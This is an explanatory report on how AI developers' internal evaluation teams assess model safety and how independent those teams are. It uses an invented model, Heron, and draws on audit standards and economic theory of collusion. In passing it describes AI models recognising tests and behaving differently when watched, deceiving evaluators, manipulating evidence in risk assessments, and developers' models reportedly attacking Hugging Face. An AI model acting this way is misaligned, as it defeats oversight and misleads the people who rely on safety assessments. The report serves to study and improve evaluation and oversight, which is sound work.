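# Independent evaluation teams inside AI developers and the reliability of safety assessments

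## What internal evaluation teams do and what makes an assessment reliable

An internal evaluation team is a group of employees at an AI developer who test a model for safety, or review such tests, but did not build the model. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest American developers, test their models before release and sometimes during training. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that researchers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, for example in hacking or biology, while others test for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody asked it to do.

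The results feed into a safety assessment, which is the whole process from testing a model to writing a judgement of its risk. The company relies on that judgement when it decides whether to release the model or train it further. Parts of the judgement are made public in a system card, which developers publish with a new model, or in a risk report, which argues at greater length how much risk a company's models pose.

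A developer that assesses the safety of its own model is judging a product it sells. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, cites the engineers' association IEEE, which calls letting developers certify their own software a clear conflict of interest. One possible remedy is to have staff who did not build the model assess it, but whether this makes assessments more reliable is an open question.

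### One assessment, step by step

Suppose a developer has just trained a model called Heron, which can break into the control system of a town's waterworks and stop the pumps without human guidance. Nobody at the company knows this yet. The model and the hazard are invented, but the steps below follow two real documents, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The OpenAI details come from the April 2025 version. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its framework, weeks after its own models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

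Evaluation teams start by choosing which threats to assess. Staff specialists, often advised by outside experts, write a threat model, which is an account of how an AI system could lead to a particular harm. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Heron's skill with waterworks falls under cyberattacks. OpenAI counts only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds in each area: "High" for models that make existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and "Critical" for models that open a new kind of route.

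Evaluation teams do not routinely test for hazards that are not on the list. OpenAI also requires that a tracked threat be measurable, so a threat can drop out of regular testing partly because it is hard to test. In 2025 the company moved nuclear and radiological threats to a secondary list for further research, and noted that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

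People who know the field usually then turn the threat into tests. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers, and sets in advance the score that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. For harder cases it adds "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to provoke dangerous output. Heron's testers build forty practice networks, each containing a simulated water plant.

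A test can measure the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, cites "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player hunts for a hidden piece of text on a deliberately weakened computer. Success might reflect real skill at attacking systems or merely skill at puzzles. A test can also be so hard that a model capable of real damage fails it.

The next step is elicitation, the effort to draw out everything the model can do. A model that refuses dangerous requests, or that lacks the right tools, will score below its true ability. OpenAI therefore aims to test at the highest settings, on a version of the model that almost never refuses, and with the best available scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and keeps it working through a long task. Even then, it treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model could do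 in the world. The staff who run the tests do most of this work, but they probably need the model's builders to produce the version that almost never refuses. Testers introduce errors when they stop early and assume the model can do no more than they have seen.

Test results can also be distorted when a model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. The model may then behave differently, so good conduct in the test may not carry over to ordinary use. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned in a statement quoted by NPR that evaluators are losing the ability to test models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching.

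Plenty goes wrong in scoring, even though it looks mechanical. According to the Frontier Model Forum, outsiders who repeat a developer's tests often find mistakes in how the developer ran them. Small changes in a prompt's wording can shift the result, as can the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's answers are. Heron breaks into two of its forty networks, and the testers score every attempt correctly.

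After testing, developers write up what the results mean. OpenAI staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report. If the model crosses a threshold, they also prepare a Safeguards Report, which sets out how the harm could happen, what safeguards exist against it and how much risk remains. Anthropic's subject experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all the company's publicly deployed models and some internal ones. The ideal for such documents is the safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers are some way from this standard. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called it an aspiration and acknowledged how hard it would be to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

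A bad inference can make an assessment unreliable even when the testing is good. The Frontier Model Forum lists several common ones, including treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence and being too confident about an attacker's limits. Heron's report contains a simple example, in which "broke into two of forty practice networks" becomes "cannot attack a waterworks".

The draft goes to reviewers. At OpenAI, the reviewers are the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders that can decide whether a threshold has been crossed or ask for a deep dive. Anthropic asks for internal feedback focused on weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and usually consults trusted outsiders too. Reviewers who work from documents can miss problems because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, such documents describe a system's intended design, which may differ from how it runs in practice.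 A reader of Heron's report, for example, can't tell from the score alone that the testers gave it one hour per network.

Executives make the final decision. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive names decides, and can act without the Safety Advisory Group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the Risk Report. They must then send the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, so staff criticism reaches people other than the two who made the decision.

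Safety assessments now inform decisions other than release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it is released to the public. The company also wants structured safety documentation before it continues any large run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Its judgements can change between these decisions. OpenAI first said that its model Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. After further evaluations, *Path to Astra* reports, OpenAI concluded that it did.

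### Four roles inside the company

"The safety team" could mean any of four groups of people.

| Role | What they do | Question they answer |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own testing | The people who train the model test it as they go | Is the model we are building safe? |
| Separate evaluation team | Employees who did not build the model run tests on it | What can this model do, and how does it behave? |
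| Internal reviewer | Staff read the finished assessment and challenge it | Does the evidence support the conclusion? |
| Internal audit | Staff check the company's controls and report to the board | Did the company follow its own rules? |

OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, is an example of a separate evaluation team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work by subject. OpenAI denies disbanding the team but says that different research leaders now handle cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to the head of safety.

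The Safety Advisory Group fits the role of internal reviewer, since it judges reports that others have written, but it is less clearly separate from the people who build the models. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, and nothing in the 2025 framework bars someone who helped to build a model from reviewing it. NTIA proposes a stricter test, saying that an audit of an AI system should check for review by someone with enough authority who took no direct part in developing or operating the system.

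Internal audit is the role most often missing from developers' published rules. Anthropic comes close with a regular internal review of how it carries out its policy. It also commissions an outside review about once a year, which covers procedure but not whether the company reached the right conclusions. Heron's developer could easily pass such a review because it completed every step, even though it missed the hazard.

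People from other organisations now work close to internal evaluation teams. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators in November 2026 and promised them access to some of the internal resources its own researchers use. An outside evaluator who works inside the developer is called an embedded assessor, and may use the same systems as the internal team but answers to a different employer.

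### What reliability means

The test accurately measured how many networks Heron broke into, which was two out of forty, and another team repeating it under the same conditions would get about the same number. But all forty networks used control software from a single manufacturer, and Heron had one hour for each. With a day and better tools, it would have broken into twenty-five. The company released a dangerous model because the assessment's conclusion went beyond what the test supported.

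Reliability is therefore a property of the whole assessment, and it has four parts: few misses, few false alarms, repeatability and faithful reporting. Misses and false alarms need separate counts. The miss rate is the share of real hazards that an assessment fails to find:

miss rate = real hazards missed ÷ all real hazards

If a model has ten real hazards and the assessment raises eight warnings, six of them correct, it misses four of the ten hazards, a miss rate of 40%. Two of the eight warnings, or 25%, are false alarms. The miss rate alone is a poor guide because a team could reduce it to zero by declaring everything dangerous. OpenAI aims for evaluations with "high precision and high recall", meaning few false alarms and few misses. Precision is the share of warnings that are correct (75% in the example), and recall is the share of real hazards that the evaluators find (60%). In practice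 nobody has the complete list of real hazards, so any estimate of the miss rate depends on what later tests or accidents reveal.

An assessment is repeatable if a second team following the same procedure would reach the same judgement. Repeatability guarantees little by itself. Heron's assessment is repeatable, yet it missed a hazard, and a second team with the same forty networks and the same hour would miss it too.

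Faithful reporting means that the written account matches what the testers found. If the testers had recorded the one-hour limit and an editor had cut it, the report would not be faithful. Readers outside the company often cannot check, because system cards can give little detail on how developers obtained their results, as NPR notes. Anthropic promises to disclose every redaction in the public version of a Risk Report, so readers can at least see where something is missing.

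Uptake, which is separate from reliability, is whether a finding reaches the people who decide and changes what they do. NTIA observes that the effect of internal evaluations depends on how staff communicate them inside the company and on how much management cares. A flawless report on Heron has no uptake if no executive reads it, while a mistaken warning has plenty if it delays a harmless model. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says it has held back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. If this is accurate, it is evidence of uptake, but it does not show how many hazards the assessment missed.

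### What a fair comparison would need

Suppose the people who built Heron and a separate team run the same tests. The team's separation could affect any of the four parts of reliability, or only uptake, and it could make some of them worse. Separation also comes in degrees, because the builders can have more or less control over each of the team's reporting line, budget, pay, access and right to speak.

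A fair comparison would give both groups the same model and equal time, computing power and access. It would also use hazards already known to a referee, who could then count what each group misses. No such comparison appears to be public, though one may exist inside a company, since firms often keep their internal evaluations private, as NTIA points out. Without one, a developer whose separate team catches a hazard like Heron's cannot tell whether the team caught it because it was separate or because it had a better test and an extra week.

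## How organisational independence is defined and how AI developers arrange it

Organisational independence is the degree to which a team is free from control by the people whose work it judges. Most teams have it only in some respects. At Heron's developer, for example, the evaluators might report to a safety director who has no part in training models, yet receive a bonus when Heron goes on sale. The table below splits independence into nine parts that an outsider could check through documents and interviews.

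| Part | What to check |
|---|---|
| Reporting line | Who manages the team, and can its head speak to the board without that manager in the room? |
| Budget and hiring | Who decides what the team can spend and how many people it can hire? |
| Pay and equity | Do the evaluators earn more if the model comes out on time, and do they own shares in the company? |
| Choice of tests | Can the team test for a hazard that the builders left off the list? |
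| Access | Can the team use a version of the model without safeguards, and see training data and logs? |
| Time | Who sets the deadline for testing, and can the team extend it? |
| Power to delay | Can the team hold up a release, or only advise against it? |
| Right to publish | Can the team publish its findings, or can managers cut or withhold them? |
| Protection from dismissal | Who can fire the team's head, and what happens to staff who report a problem? |

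A poor assessment does not prove that a team lacked independence. Heron's evaluators gave the model one hour per network. If the builders imposed that limit to protect a launch date, the evaluators did not control their own time. If the evaluators chose it, they made a mistake they were free to avoid. It is also unclear why the forty networks had control software from a single manufacturer. A manager may have refused to pay for a wider range, or nobody on the team may have thought of it.

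Pay is probably the biggest obstacle to independence for employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the condition that outside organisations assessing its models should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Employees who live on the company's salary can't meet that condition, so an internal team can't be independent of the company, even if it is independent of the people who build the models.

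### The standard for internal auditors

The most detailed rules on independence inside a company come from internal auditing, where auditors check the company's controls and report to its board. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) define independence as "freedom from conditions that impair" the auditors' ability to do their work without bias, and set out who should control what.

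The head of internal audit, known as the chief audit executive, reports directly to the board. The board approves the audit plan, budget and staffing, and authorises the chief audit executive's appointment and removal. The board and the chief audit executive should also meet at least once a year without senior managers present. On the chief audit executive's pay, the board only gives its views to management.

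The head of internal audit usually has two reporting lines. The board oversees the substance of the work, while a senior manager, ideally the chief executive, handles administration such as expenses. The Institute of Internal Auditors sees an advantage in this arrangement because it gives auditors access to senior managers and the standing to challenge them. It becomes a problem when auditors check the work of the manager they report to. The standards give the example of an auditor who reports to the chief financial officer and audits the treasury, which reports to the same person. An AI developer would have the same problem if its evaluation team's manager also ran model training.

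Other warning signs from internal auditing are also easy to apply to AI evaluation teams. Managers might narrow the scope of an audit after the board has approved it, hand over information late, cut the budget until the auditors can't do their job, or press them to change a finding. The chief audit executive must tell the board about any such incident and confirm at least once a year that the audit function is still independent.

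Another rule covers people who change roles. If the head of internal audit temporarily runs another part of the business, an independent third party must check that part during the assignment and for twelve months afterwards. If the head had spent a few months designing Heron's safeguards, for example, someone else would have to check them for the following year. AI developers would find this awkward, because the people best able to check a safeguard are often the few who know how to build one.

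The standards offer much less on two of the nine parts. Internal auditors advise and report, but they do not decide whether a product goes on sale. They must also protect confidential information from unauthorised disclosure, so they have no general right to publish. An evaluation team could therefore meet nearly every rule on independence, and the company could still release a dangerous model without telling the public what the team had found.

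### Proposals for internal audit at AI developers

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2024) looked at public information about the leading developers and found none that seemed to have such a function. He noted that companies might have one they had not made public, or might call it something else.

His proposal builds on the Three Lines Model, a scheme that most listed companies use to divide responsibility for risk. The first line makes the product and is responsible for its risks. The second line supplies expertise, monitors the first and challenges it. Internal auditors form the third line, which stays out of core operations and reports to the board. Heron's builders are in the first line. A separate evaluation team that reports to an executive would normally count as second line, even if its members never worked on the model, because its findings reach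 the board through management.

This matters because board members often work part-time and rely on executives for information, and executives may leave out what the board would rather not hear. Schuett describes a chief risk officer who tells the board how large the risks are and a head of internal audit who tells it how far to trust that assessment. In Heron's case, the risk officer would report that the model cannot attack a waterworks, and the auditor would add that the claim rests on forty practice networks with the same control software.

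The proposal gives auditors several ways to check a developer's evaluations. They could examine how the company decides which tests to run, since it may never test for some capabilities. They could try to predict later test results from early ones to find out how well the results generalise. They could also sit in on discussions of the results and challenge interpretations that suit the people who want to ship the model. Auditors with enough technical skill could test whether a model deceives its evaluators.

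The auditors' work would extend beyond evaluations. A developer that has promised to pause when its safeguards are inadequate has a strong incentive to conclude that they are adequate. Auditors could attend meetings and interview staff to see whether the company was following its safety framework in substance or only as a formality. They could also take reports from whistleblowers, who might trust an auditor more than a manager and could speak to one without sending sensitive information outside the company.

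Schuett acknowledges that auditors slow decisions down and that executives who expect criticism may resist them. Senior managers can also informally influence auditors who are formally independent. Recruitment may be harder still, because few people know both AI and internal auditing. He proposes training some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing. He also warns that boards can tire of too many separate reports, so he wants the different reviewers to coordinate and, where it makes sense, to report together.

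Schuett left open how a developer would set up such a function. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) worked through four choices involved in doing so in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*.

Auditors can examine the model itself, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring) or the way the company makes decisions. Checking the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it costs the most, delays releases the most and produces findings that go out of date fastest, as people discover new ways to get past safeguards. Checking how decisions are made is cheap, and the findings last longer, but a company can have sound procedures and poor technical controls. Gomez and colleagues point to the credit agency Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach but failed to patch known weaknesses. Auditors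 reviewing decision-making at Heron's developer would find every form signed, but they would have little chance of noticing that all the practice networks came from one manufacturer unless they also examined the evaluations.

A company can have its own staff carry out audits, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Its own staff know how the company works and can see sensitive material without taking it outside, but outsiders may suspect them of bias in judging their own company. An outside firm looks more independent, but it may also want to sell the company consulting services, and it knows less about how the company works. Giving it sensitive information also creates a larger security risk. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, with an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists, so that the company can keep its most sensitive material with its own auditors. This arrangement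 requires more coordination and can make it unclear who is responsible for a finding.

The choice between outsourcing audit and keeping it in-house need not be permanent. Monzo, a British bank, fully outsourced its audit function in 2018, then combined outside and in-house auditors, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024. An AI developer that recruits auditors from its own safety teams would need a cooling-off period so that nobody audits a control they recently helped to design.

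In most industries, auditors review high-risk areas about once a year. That is slow for AI. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 110 days between major model releases, so about three models would come out between annual audits. They suggest keeping annual audits for governance, which changes slowly, and auditing more often after an incident or an unexpected jump in capability. A rapid one-off review takes six to eight weeks, which is up to half the time between releases. Automated checks could run continuously, but someone would have to check the software that runs them. More frequent audits also take safety staff away from their own work to give interviews and find records.

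**What auditors may see.** Here the proposal separates four kinds of information, and Heron shows why each matters:

- *Structural information*, such as organisation charts and board minutes, would show that the evaluators report to a safety director.
- *Procedural information*, such as written testing methods, might show that they were supposed to give Heron a day on each network.
- *Operational information*, such as interviews and incident records, would reveal that they gave it an hour.
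- *Technical information*, such as logs and access to the test systems, would reveal that all forty networks ran the same control software.

Internal auditors in other industries expect unrestricted access to whatever they need. AI developers have reason to hesitate to grant this, because a thief could misuse a stolen model or the details of its safeguards. To reduce this risk, Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms, monitored sessions and access that expires. They say that if a company still refuses to open its technical records, auditors should state openly that they can offer only limited assurance.

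These trade-offs come from reasoning and from practice in other industries, since there was no internal audit function at an AI developer to study. A developer can use them to see what it would have to decide, but not to tell which option would have caught more hazards.

### How Anthropic arranges it

Anthropic's rules require that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is outside management, receive each Risk Report and the staff comments on it. The trust can also elect and remove some of the company's directors. According to Anthropic's change log, since April 2026 the trust can also ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, approves the company's choice of outside reviewers, and receives regular briefings.

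These new powers make it harder for executives to pick a friendly outside reviewer. But they do not let the trust hire, pay or dismiss the employees who run the tests, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still approve the Risk Report.

The 2025 version of the policy already gave Anthropic staff a way to report breaches anonymously. In early 2026 the company updated its policy on reporting and retaliation, adding more channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. How much these measures protect evaluators depends on whether staff trust them, which can't be determined from a published policy.

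Anthropic has an Alignment Stress-Testing team whose explicit mandate, according to Schuett, is to show how the company's own methods for keeping models under control could fail. This mandate gives the team unusual freedom over what to test, because finding a flaw in the company's approach counts as doing the job well. But it is little evidence of who sets the team's budget or whether the team can delay a release.

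Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a measurable goal for another kind of internal testing, which is finding ways around the company's safeguards. Anthropic wants its staff to become better at this than all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to do the same. The goal is useful because it compares insiders with outsiders on the same task, but it measures skill, so a team could reach it without being independent.

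The policy's recommendations for the whole industry are more demanding, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them on its own. The company argues that third parties should ultimately decide whether a developer's safety arguments are good enough. It also recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers have controls that stop even their chief executives from getting around the rules on how staff use their models.

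Using AI systems in risk assessments raises a problem of independence that the audit profession did not have to consider. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of part of the risk assessment. Claude has no salary or shares, but the company trained it and can retrain it, so it is hardly an independent reviewer. Anthropic also warns that when AI systems do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, staff must consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

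All these arrangements rest on a policy that the company can rewrite. Anthropic put five versions into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes, such as the trust's new powers, strengthened outside oversight, but the company could also reverse them. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, identifies points at which executives, the board and the trust can veto big advances in capability, and thinks these are among the few parts of the policy that matter. But he reads the policy as a plan that depends on trust in the company, since nothing in it firmly binds Anthropic.

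### How OpenAI and the other developers arrange it

OpenAI's published structure gives its executives more control. Measured against the internal audit standard, its weak point is how members of the Safety Advisory Group are appointed. A member who wants another one-year term needs the approval of the leaders whose decisions the group reviews. The board can reverse a decision, which is a check on those leaders, but it must first learn that something is wrong. If the board is told only that Heron "cannot attack a waterworks", it has no reason to step in.

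OpenAI's evaluators are a step further from the board because their leaders report to the head of safety. This reporting line separates them from product managers, but it also means that management could reorganise the Preparedness team in the summer of 2026. Under the internal audit standard, by contrast, managers could not remove the head of the function without the board's authorisation.

The table sets the two companies' rules beside the standard on the four points that are easiest to compare. OpenAI was revising its framework in August 2026, so its column may soon be out of date.

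| | Internal audit standard (January 2024) | Anthropic (April to July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the findings? | The board, directly from the auditors | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, then the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive; a board committee can review the decision |
| Who appoints the reviewers? | The board authorises the appointment and removal of the head of audit | The company chooses outside reviewers and the trust approves them | Company leaders appoint the Safety Advisory Group |
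| Who decides what to examine? | The board approves the audit plan | The company sets the capability thresholds | The company chooses three areas to track; the group can ask for a deep dive |
| Who makes the decision? | Auditors advise, and others decide | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the Risk Report | The chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse it |

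Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has taken a different approach to one part of independence. Before release, staff outside model development may run what the laboratory calls "assurance evaluations". Schuett explains that these use prompts the developers cannot see. This stops the developers from training a model, deliberately or by accident, to do well on the exact questions in the test. If Heron's developers had known the forty practice networks in advance, for instance, they could have trained it to refuse only the attacks on those forty.

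Keeping prompts secret from a model's builders protects the test but not the people who run it, who could still answer to the same executive as the builders. Schuett also mentions Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, but at the time he saw it as mostly concerned with upholding the company's ethics principles, a narrower job than overseeing risk across the company.

Internal audit is standard at companies listed on the stock market, such as Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, unlike at young private companies such as xAI. But internal auditors may spend their time on accounts, fraud and computer security and never look at a dangerous-capability test. Their value to a safety assessment depends on whether the board has put model evaluations in the audit plan and whether they have the skill to judge them.

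### What rules and pledges require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest into a developer's internal structure. Commitment 8 of the code, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, divides responsibility for the most serious risks among four parties:

- A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages risk.
- Executives who run research or products own the risks that their work creates.
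- At least one executive who does not run research or products supports and monitors the risk work, including risk assessments.
- Someone such as a head of internal audit tells the board whether the whole process is adequate.

An internal audit function or its equivalent should support the last of these, with outside help where appropriate. A company that adopts all four arrangements can presume it has met this part of the commitment. Other arrangements may also satisfy it, and smaller companies face lighter requirements.

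The third arrangement comes closest to requiring an independent evaluation team, because it takes responsibility for risk assessments away from the executives who run research and products. However, this separation applies only at executive level. The code sets requirements for evaluators' expertise and resources but does not exclude people who helped build the model.

Those resources cover several of the nine parts in some detail. Evaluators should have adequate staff and computing power, information about the model, and access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which would have given Heron's team far more than an hour per network. It also lists signs of a healthy attitude to risk, such as enough independence for staff who assess risks, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and no retaliation against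 people who report concerns to the authorities. These are examples, so a company has some freedom in how it responds to them.

The code also requires developers to bring in outside evaluators who have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. A company can do without them if its model is as safe as one that has already been through a full assessment, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Both this requirement and the one for internal independence leave room for judgement.

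Only companies that sign the code take on these commitments. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Commitment 8.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence focuses more on outside checks. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Anthropic describes the accord as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it also covers internal controls and a board committee.

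Internal controls and a board committee could help an evaluation team, but neither makes the team independent. A company could have a committee that meets every month and still let the people who build a model choose its tests. The accord is also voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, takes a narrower approach. As signed in September 2025, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It does not require them to hire an outside auditor or to separate evaluators from builders. It protects employees who assess or manage the most serious safety risks from retaliation when they report a danger, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns. An evaluator who thought Heron could stop a town's water supply could report it with less fear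 of losing their job, though the law would give them no say over how long the test lasts.

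## Why separation could make assessments better or worse in theory

Rules on reporting lines and budgets are based on the idea that safety assessments improve when the people who write them are more separate from the people who built the AI system. There are good reasons to expect this, and some to expect the opposite. Economists have studied the same problem in factories, companies and courts, using simple mathematical models of people with different goals and information. They did not design these models for AI developers, so the results apply only as far as the assumptions fit.

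### Why separation could help

Builders usually want their own system to pass, because they have spent months on it and finding a hazard would mean delay and more work. This can distort an assessment even if nobody lies. A tester who hopes that Heron is safe may stop after an hour of failed attacks, when one who hopes to find a hazard would carry on until the next day. Separate staff can also have reasons to want a pass. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that the company can meet a launch date. Separation removes that pressure only if the managers responsible for the launch date have no influence over the team's pay, budget or deadline.

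A company could ask one group to look for evidence both for and against a release. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason why this may fail, which *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) summarises and extends. In this argument, a decision maker can choose option A, option B or the status quo. Finding evidence for A or for B takes effort that nobody else can verify. The evidence is also hard to verify, so the decision maker can base rewards only on the final decision.

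Suppose one researcher finds both kinds of evidence. The two cancel out, and the decision maker keeps the status quo, as if the researcher had found nothing. The researcher therefore earns no more for a thorough search than for no search. Two researchers assigned to argue opposite sides don't have this problem, because each gains when the decision moves toward their side. At Heron's developer, the builders could argue for a full release and the evaluators against any release, with a limited release as the status quo.

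By this reasoning, the best evaluation team is partisan. *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to contracts that also reward the information itself, and concludes that partisan experts cost less to hire than impartial ones. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job is to find flaws in the company's approach, fits the idea fairly well. But Beniers and colleagues assume that researchers can't forge or conceal evidence. Evaluators of AI systems have more room to interpret the evidence, and a team that gains from every warning may raise more false alarms.

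Separation could also bring fresh assumptions. *Frontier AI Auditing* distinguishes developers' limited ability to foresee the outside risks of their systems from the problem of bad incentives. If Heron's builders have only worked with one manufacturer's control software, they may sincerely believe that forty copies of it make a broad test, but someone who has worked at several water companies would probably disagree.

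This benefit comes from the separate team having different knowledge, which a different manager does not guarantee. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) points out that most members of internal red teams, the groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses, are adult technical professionals who test for failures they can imagine themselves. A separate team hired from the same pool of people will test for much the same failures.

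The problem can also arise when AI systems do the checking. *aipsy-judge* (2026) examines AI graders that score chatbots' answers for psychological safety, and argues that a grader trained by the same company as the chatbot shares the chatbot's blind spots. According to the paper, Google's Gemini failed as a judge of answers from its own model family because both had similar training. Averaging the scores of several companies' graders did not remove the problem. The paper promotes a rival grader, so its claims call for some caution, but the mechanism is plausible.

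Finally, separation can make findings harder to suppress. Beniers and colleagues describe a theory by Milgrom and Roberts (1986) in which interested parties can hide information but can't alter it. A sophisticated decision maker treats silence as a warning, but an unsophisticated one learns only what somebody chooses to reveal, and so benefits from hearing several parties with conflicting interests. Executives who hear only from Heron's builders may never learn about the one-hour limit, but evaluators with their own route to the board have a reason to mention it. For outside evaluators, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets two minimum conditions that serve the same purpose: full editorial control and no payment that depends on the outcome.

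### When evaluators side with the builders

An evaluator who is formally separate may still have reasons to please the builders. Tirole (1985) studied this in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, using a model of an owner, a supervisor and a worker. In his main example, the worker makes parts, and the supervisor is a production engineer who inspects a sample and tells the owner how many are faulty. The owner sees only that the parts have arrived, so the engineer can understate the number of faults without being caught.

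If the owner can see every payment among the three, she can solve the problem cheaply. She pays the engineer a fixed wage whatever he reports, so he has no reason to lie, and she bases the worker's pay on the report. This fails if the engineer and the worker can trade favours that she can't see. The worker loses money whenever the engineer reports a fault, so he can offer the engineer part of that money to keep quiet. In this extreme case the engineer's reports become worthless, and the owner does better not to employ him.

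The favours need not be money, and Tirole thought they usually weren't. He cited studies of French organisations by the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen mostly sided with their workers and were hard to get information from. An evaluator at an AI developer may want early access to the next model, a job on the builders' team or just friendly relations with the builders. A fixed salary with no bonus would not remove any of these incentives.

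Tirole's result weakens if the owner can later observe something about the true quality of the parts, because she can then reward the engineer for accuracy. An AI developer could reward accuracy about common faults that appear soon after release, but would struggle to do so for a rare catastrophe, which might not happen for years even if the hazard is real.

Long relationships make favours easier to trade. Tirole saw this as one explanation for why organisations hire consulting firms and why civil servants move from post to post. AI developers could rotate their evaluators for the same reason, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that rotation breaks continuity and that each newcomer has to learn the developer's systems.

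Later work found further complications:

- Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, compared internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, with external ones, who cost money but don't. A harsher punishment for the manager raises the bribe he is willing to offer, and so makes collusion more expensive to prevent. Builders who face severe penalties for a hazard would likewise have more reason to talk the evaluators round.
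- Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added deals in which the worker pays the supervisor to stop looking. An evaluator who agrees to leave a test off the list never has to write a false report, which makes the deal hard to detect.
- *Internal controls, collusion, and hierarchical structure* considers whether a control is worth having at all. When collusion is easy, a new internal control can raise expected output and still reduce the combined payoff of the owner and staff.

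Kofman and Lawarree assume, but do not show, that external auditors are honest. In their model, these auditors are also useful only when they have good information. Separation makes that information harder to get.

### What separation could cost

Builders know what went into training, which prompts and tools bring out a system's best performance, and where it behaved oddly during development. A separate team has to learn this or do without it. Participants in a workshop reported in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested that developers write the baseline account of how their system could cause harm, and that external evaluators check, challenge or extend it using independent information. This would keep the builders' knowledge in the assessment, but the evaluators would start from the builders' list of threats and might not look far beyond it.

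Separate teams also tend to get involved late. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who knows too little about a proposal will usually approve it for fear of picking something worse, so her subordinate has the real authority. The paper's examples include company directors and outside thesis examiners, who usually have to approve a document if they get involved only once it is finished. Evaluators with a veto may likewise know too little to use it if they first see Heron a week before launch.

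Early involvement also has a drawback. Beniers and colleagues show that when two advocates search at the same time, one's early discovery can remove the other's reason to continue, unless the decision maker pays both more than their effort costs. If they search one after the other, the decision maker can set the second advocate's reward based on what the first found. This is cheaper, but it either delays the decision or leaves less time for each search.

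**Builders who stop looking.** Aghion and Tirole's main result concerns initiative. A superior and a subordinate both investigate possible projects, and each decides how much effort to spend. With probability E the superior learns enough to choose for herself, and she then overrules the subordinate whenever they disagree. Otherwise she accepts his proposal, if he has learned enough to make one. The subordinate gets his preferred project, worth b to him, only when he is informed and she isn't. The return on his effort is therefore

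(1 − E) × b

which shrinks as she investigates more.

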